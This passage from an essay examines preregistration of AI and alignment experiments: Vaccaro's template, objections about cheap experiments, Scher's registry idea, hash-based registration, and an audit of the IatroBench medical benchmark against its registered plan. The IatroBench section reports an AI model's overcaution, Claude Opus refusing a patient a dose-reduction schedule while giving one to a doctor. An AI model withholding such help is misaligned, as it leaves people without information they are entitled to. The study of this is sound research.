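| Later stages | Rules for changing the design after a pilot | Inventing a reason to change it |

The researcher also says where she will share the raw outputs and code, and confirms that she has not started collecting data.

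The entry in the exclusions field can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model receives 100 dangerous requests, refuses 40 and answers 60, and 15 of the answers are harmful. The harm rate is 15% if refusals count as safe answers and 25% if the researcher excludes them. If the limit were 20%, the model would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

The template accommodates researchers who do not yet know what will work mainly through its rules for later stages. In Vaccaro's example, a researcher runs a pilot and promises to add 500 tokens of context if accuracy falls below 20%, or to switch to a backup set of harder questions if it exceeds 90%. Such a rule binds her only if it names both the trigger and the response. A promise to "make the task harder if necessary" would let her decide later. METR could have set a limit of this kind on withheld tasks, and Anthropic could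 have set one on mentions of a test.

Alignment researchers would have to add fields to the plan for some kinds of work. A plan for a circuit experiment would need to specify the form of ablation and the measure of faithfulness, and one for a debate experiment would need to specify the baseline.

### When an experiment costs a dollar

The economists Horton, Filippas and Manning, whom Vaccaro quotes, made the most direct objection in 2023. They accept registration for traditional experiments, which are expensive, but when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes registration more necessary, because expense used to limit how many versions a researcher could try, and readers can't see how many were tried. She compares this with meta-analysis, where anyone can reanalyse published studies at almost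 no cost, yet researchers widely endorse registration because the choice of studies can change the answer.

At Horton and colleagues' price, all 2,430 anchoring experiments would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours. A researcher could search them for a good result over a weekend, as Vaccaro fears, but she could also run them all and report the full spread of results. So for cheap experiments it makes sense to register the full set of versions, as Mahale did, along with the rule for combining them. Vaccaro allows for this, partly in answer to critics who say any single registered design is arbitrary.

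The objection does not apply to expensive experiments, such as the trial with laboratory beginners, because nobody will rerun them to see whether measuring a different outcome would have changed the answer.

### Registering after a private search

A researcher can try many versions in private, register the one that worked, and run it again. Vaccaro addresses this with the field for pilot history. She says that testing fifteen prompts before settling on one can be good practice, but that readers need to know about it. A researcher could still lie, though a dated record makes lying riskier.

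How much the search matters depends on why the chosen prompt worked. Suppose the effect does not exist, and the researcher tests fifteen prompts at the usual 5% level. The chance that at least one succeeds by luck is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or about 54%. If she registers that prompt and collects new responses, it will succeed again only 5% of the time, so registration works well against luck. But if the model does respond to an odd feature of that one wording, the registered run will confirm the result almost every time, and readers will believe in a general tendency that the other fourteen prompts did not show. This is Maziarz's "pre-hacking" with much less effort, and only an honest record of the pilot tests or a wider set of registered prompts would reveal it.

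### Would open code do instead?

Machine learning researchers are already encouraged to publish their code, and some critics think this is the right safeguard for experiments that anyone can rerun. Vaccaro replies that published code lets others reproduce the final version but doesn't show the earlier ones. It also leaves the checking to reviewers with tight deadlines, who seldom test alternatives.

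She is right that open code does not record the search. But it lets a sceptic change the prompt or the judge and see whether the result holds, which registration cannot do. Researchers can easily provide both the code and a registration. Under Vaccaro's template, they provide the code, and also a full log of inputs and outputs when the model belongs to a company, since the company may change the model without changing its name.

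Vaccaro argues, as supporters of registration usually do, that it would not prevent lucky discoveries because researchers can report them as exploratory. She does not ask researchers to register exploratory work, so her template would not slow the quick early experiments that Perez recommends.

Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to encourage or require registration, or at least to ask authors whether they registered and, if not, why. Asking would take almost no effort and would show how common registration is. She also suggests that funders consider making registration a condition of grants. In economics, registration without a detailed plan changed little, which is a reason not to reward researchers merely for registering.

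### A registry for alignment research

Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers an alignment registry that would accept protocols and, if possible, be linked to a journal that guaranteed publication whatever the results. It followed discussions during SERI MATS 4.0, a training programme for alignment researchers.

His main reason was publication bias, which had also motivated the NeurIPS workshops. He also thought forecasting how an AI system will behave may require evidence from many thousands of small studies. No person could read them all, but automated researchers might, and they would need the negative results too.

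Scher nevertheless concluded that the registry did not seem a very good idea. He doubted that enough researchers would join, and he worried about these problems:

- A failed project is evidence against a technique only if the team was competent, so someone would have to review the entries, and the people able to do that may have better uses for their time.
- Some safety work is private and would never appear.
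- Some results would be dangerous to publish. A researcher who had registered should not have to release them, but her silence might itself tell others that she had found something.
- If the registry left out dangerous topics, the gaps could point a newcomer towards them. Scher suspects that this argument proves too much, since it would count against any clear map of the field.
- Writing up failures takes effort, and researchers may not bother for a venue that nobody respects.

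He suggested cheaper steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results and senior researchers speaking up for publishing them.

Most of these problems come from the journal, not the registry. A plain time-stamped record needs no reviewers and can stay private, though it would not solve publication bias on its own. The worry about dangerous results is more serious for a public registry. A researcher can file a private entry and publish it only if the results turn out to be harmless, but other researchers could not then count the failures, so the registry would lose part of the benefit that Scher wanted most.

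The field now has its own journal, the Alignment Journal, which began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its tentative policies, described in *An Alignment Journal*, include paying reviewers, which could ease the shortage of reviewers' time. It has not committed to registered reports. When a reader asked whether it would accept experimental papers based on their design, an organiser said the editorial board would decide but that this was probably a low priority, given its cost. The organiser also expected less publication bias in the conceptual work the journal would start with than in psychology. That is plausible for theory, but the journal also wants experiments that inform work on oversight and interpretability, where Mahale and the debate teams found that results depend heavily on researchers' choices.

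### Files, hashes and registry entries

AI has no official registry, so researchers register experiments in several ways. Many use the tools they already have for code. Hofman and colleagues suggest that committing a completed form, which saves a dated version of it with the project's files, could be a lightweight way to register. Merin did roughly this in a private repository.

Others publish a hash of their plan, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file. Changing a single letter of the plan gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the plan from the hash. A researcher can post the hash before the experiment and the plan afterwards, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the plan has not changed. This would suit some of the private work that worried Scher.

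| Form of registration | What outsiders can check | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commit in the team's own repository | That the plan comes before the results in the project's history | That nobody rewrote the history or altered the dates |
| Hash posted in public | That the plan has not changed since that date | That the team did not post hashes of other plans too |
| Entry in an independent registry | The date and the full wording | That the experiment had not already run |
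| Registered report | That reviewers approved the plan before they saw results | That the experiment had not already run |

The second weakness matters because a team could post the hashes of two plans that predict opposite results, then reveal only the plan whose prediction came true. Van Miltenburg and colleagues note that people can also file several registrations in an ordinary registry, but others can find the extra entries once they are public.

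None of the four forms proves that researchers registered an experiment before running it. Investigators who registered a clinical trial afterward would have to hide months of work with patients, but an experiment on a language model may take an afternoon without anyone else knowing. Researchers can offer better proof by registering a test that they could not have run yet, such as one on a model that a company has not released or on questions that another group is keeping sealed.

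### What one registered benchmark did with its plan

A public registry entry lets readers compare a plan with the finished study in detail. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether language models harm people by withholding medical information. The benchmark has 60 invented situations, 44 of which form pairs in which a patient and a doctor raise the same problem. In one, a patient with ten days of Xanax left and no doctor willing to prescribe more asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule but gave one to the doctor. Answers were scored for "omission harm" from 0 (a workable way forward) to 4 (a complete refusal to engage).

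Gringras filed eight hypotheses with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, before the main run of 3,600 answers from six models. An appendix compares each registered test with the one he ran. The main differences are:

| Registered | Run instead |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus scores every answer in the main run, and the analysis excludes pilot data | Opus scored 245 answers from the main run, and the analysis added 540 scores from a pilot |
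| First hypothesis: average the scores for each situation, leave out empty answers, and test each model | Every answer counted separately, and GPT-5.2's empty answers scored 4 |
| Second hypothesis: test each model for a gap between patients and doctors | The same tests, plus one that pooled five models |
| Fourth hypothesis: a permutation test, a statistical comparison of the models | A description of three patterns |
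| Compare Opus's scores with physicians' scores, and revise its instructions if they agree poorly | Not run |

The first hypothesis was that every model's typical omission harm is above 0.5. All six models passed the test as Gringras ran it, but only five passed under the registered analysis, where GPT-5.2 fell short (p = 0.08). Of GPT-5.2's 125 scored answers, 18 were empty, nearly all after it had used up its text limit. Gringras scored these as the worst possible omission, which raised the model's average from 0.64 to 1.13. This scoring departed from the registered plan and favoured the hypothesis, though it is defensible because an empty answer gives the user no help. The summary of results lists the hypothesis as "supported" and gives the registered result in a footnote.

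For the second hypothesis, three of the five models tested showed a significant gap after correction for multiple tests. The abstract leads with a pooled result that Gringras added later, a gap of 0.38 points (p = 0.003). Scoring by a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also showed a gap of 0.22 points, so the general finding probably does not depend on the added test. The details vary with the judge, however, as Opus's gap was 0.65 when it scored its own answers and 0.06 when Gemini scored them.

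That makes the omitted check the most serious departure. Opus's scores were the study's main measure, and the plan was to check them against physicians' scores. Two physicians scored 100 answers, but Gringras compared their scores with Gemini's instead. Only seven of those answers also had a score from Opus. Opus's scores for the seven averaged 1.43, while the two physicians' averaged 0.14 and 0.00. Seven answers are too few to settle the matter, and the physicians were using Gemini's scoring guide, which is lenient toward refusals that direct the person to other help. Still, the comparison suggests Opus might well have failed the registered check.

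The plan itself also had problems. Its third hypothesis was that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between patients and doctors. With only five models, the correlation had to be about 0.9 to be significant, so the test would probably have missed a moderate relationship. Gringras found a correlation of 0.10 and reported the hypothesis as unsupported.

The seventh hypothesis had two success criteria. It concerned situations in which caution is correct, and its target was for the models to average no more than 1 on omission harm. The formal rule was looser and required only that the upper end of the confidence interval stay below 1.5. The average was 1.15 and the interval ended at 1.37, so the models missed the target but met the rule. Gringras reported both results and counted the hypothesis as supported, which the plan permitted. The same data would have counted against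 the hypothesis if he had registered only the target.
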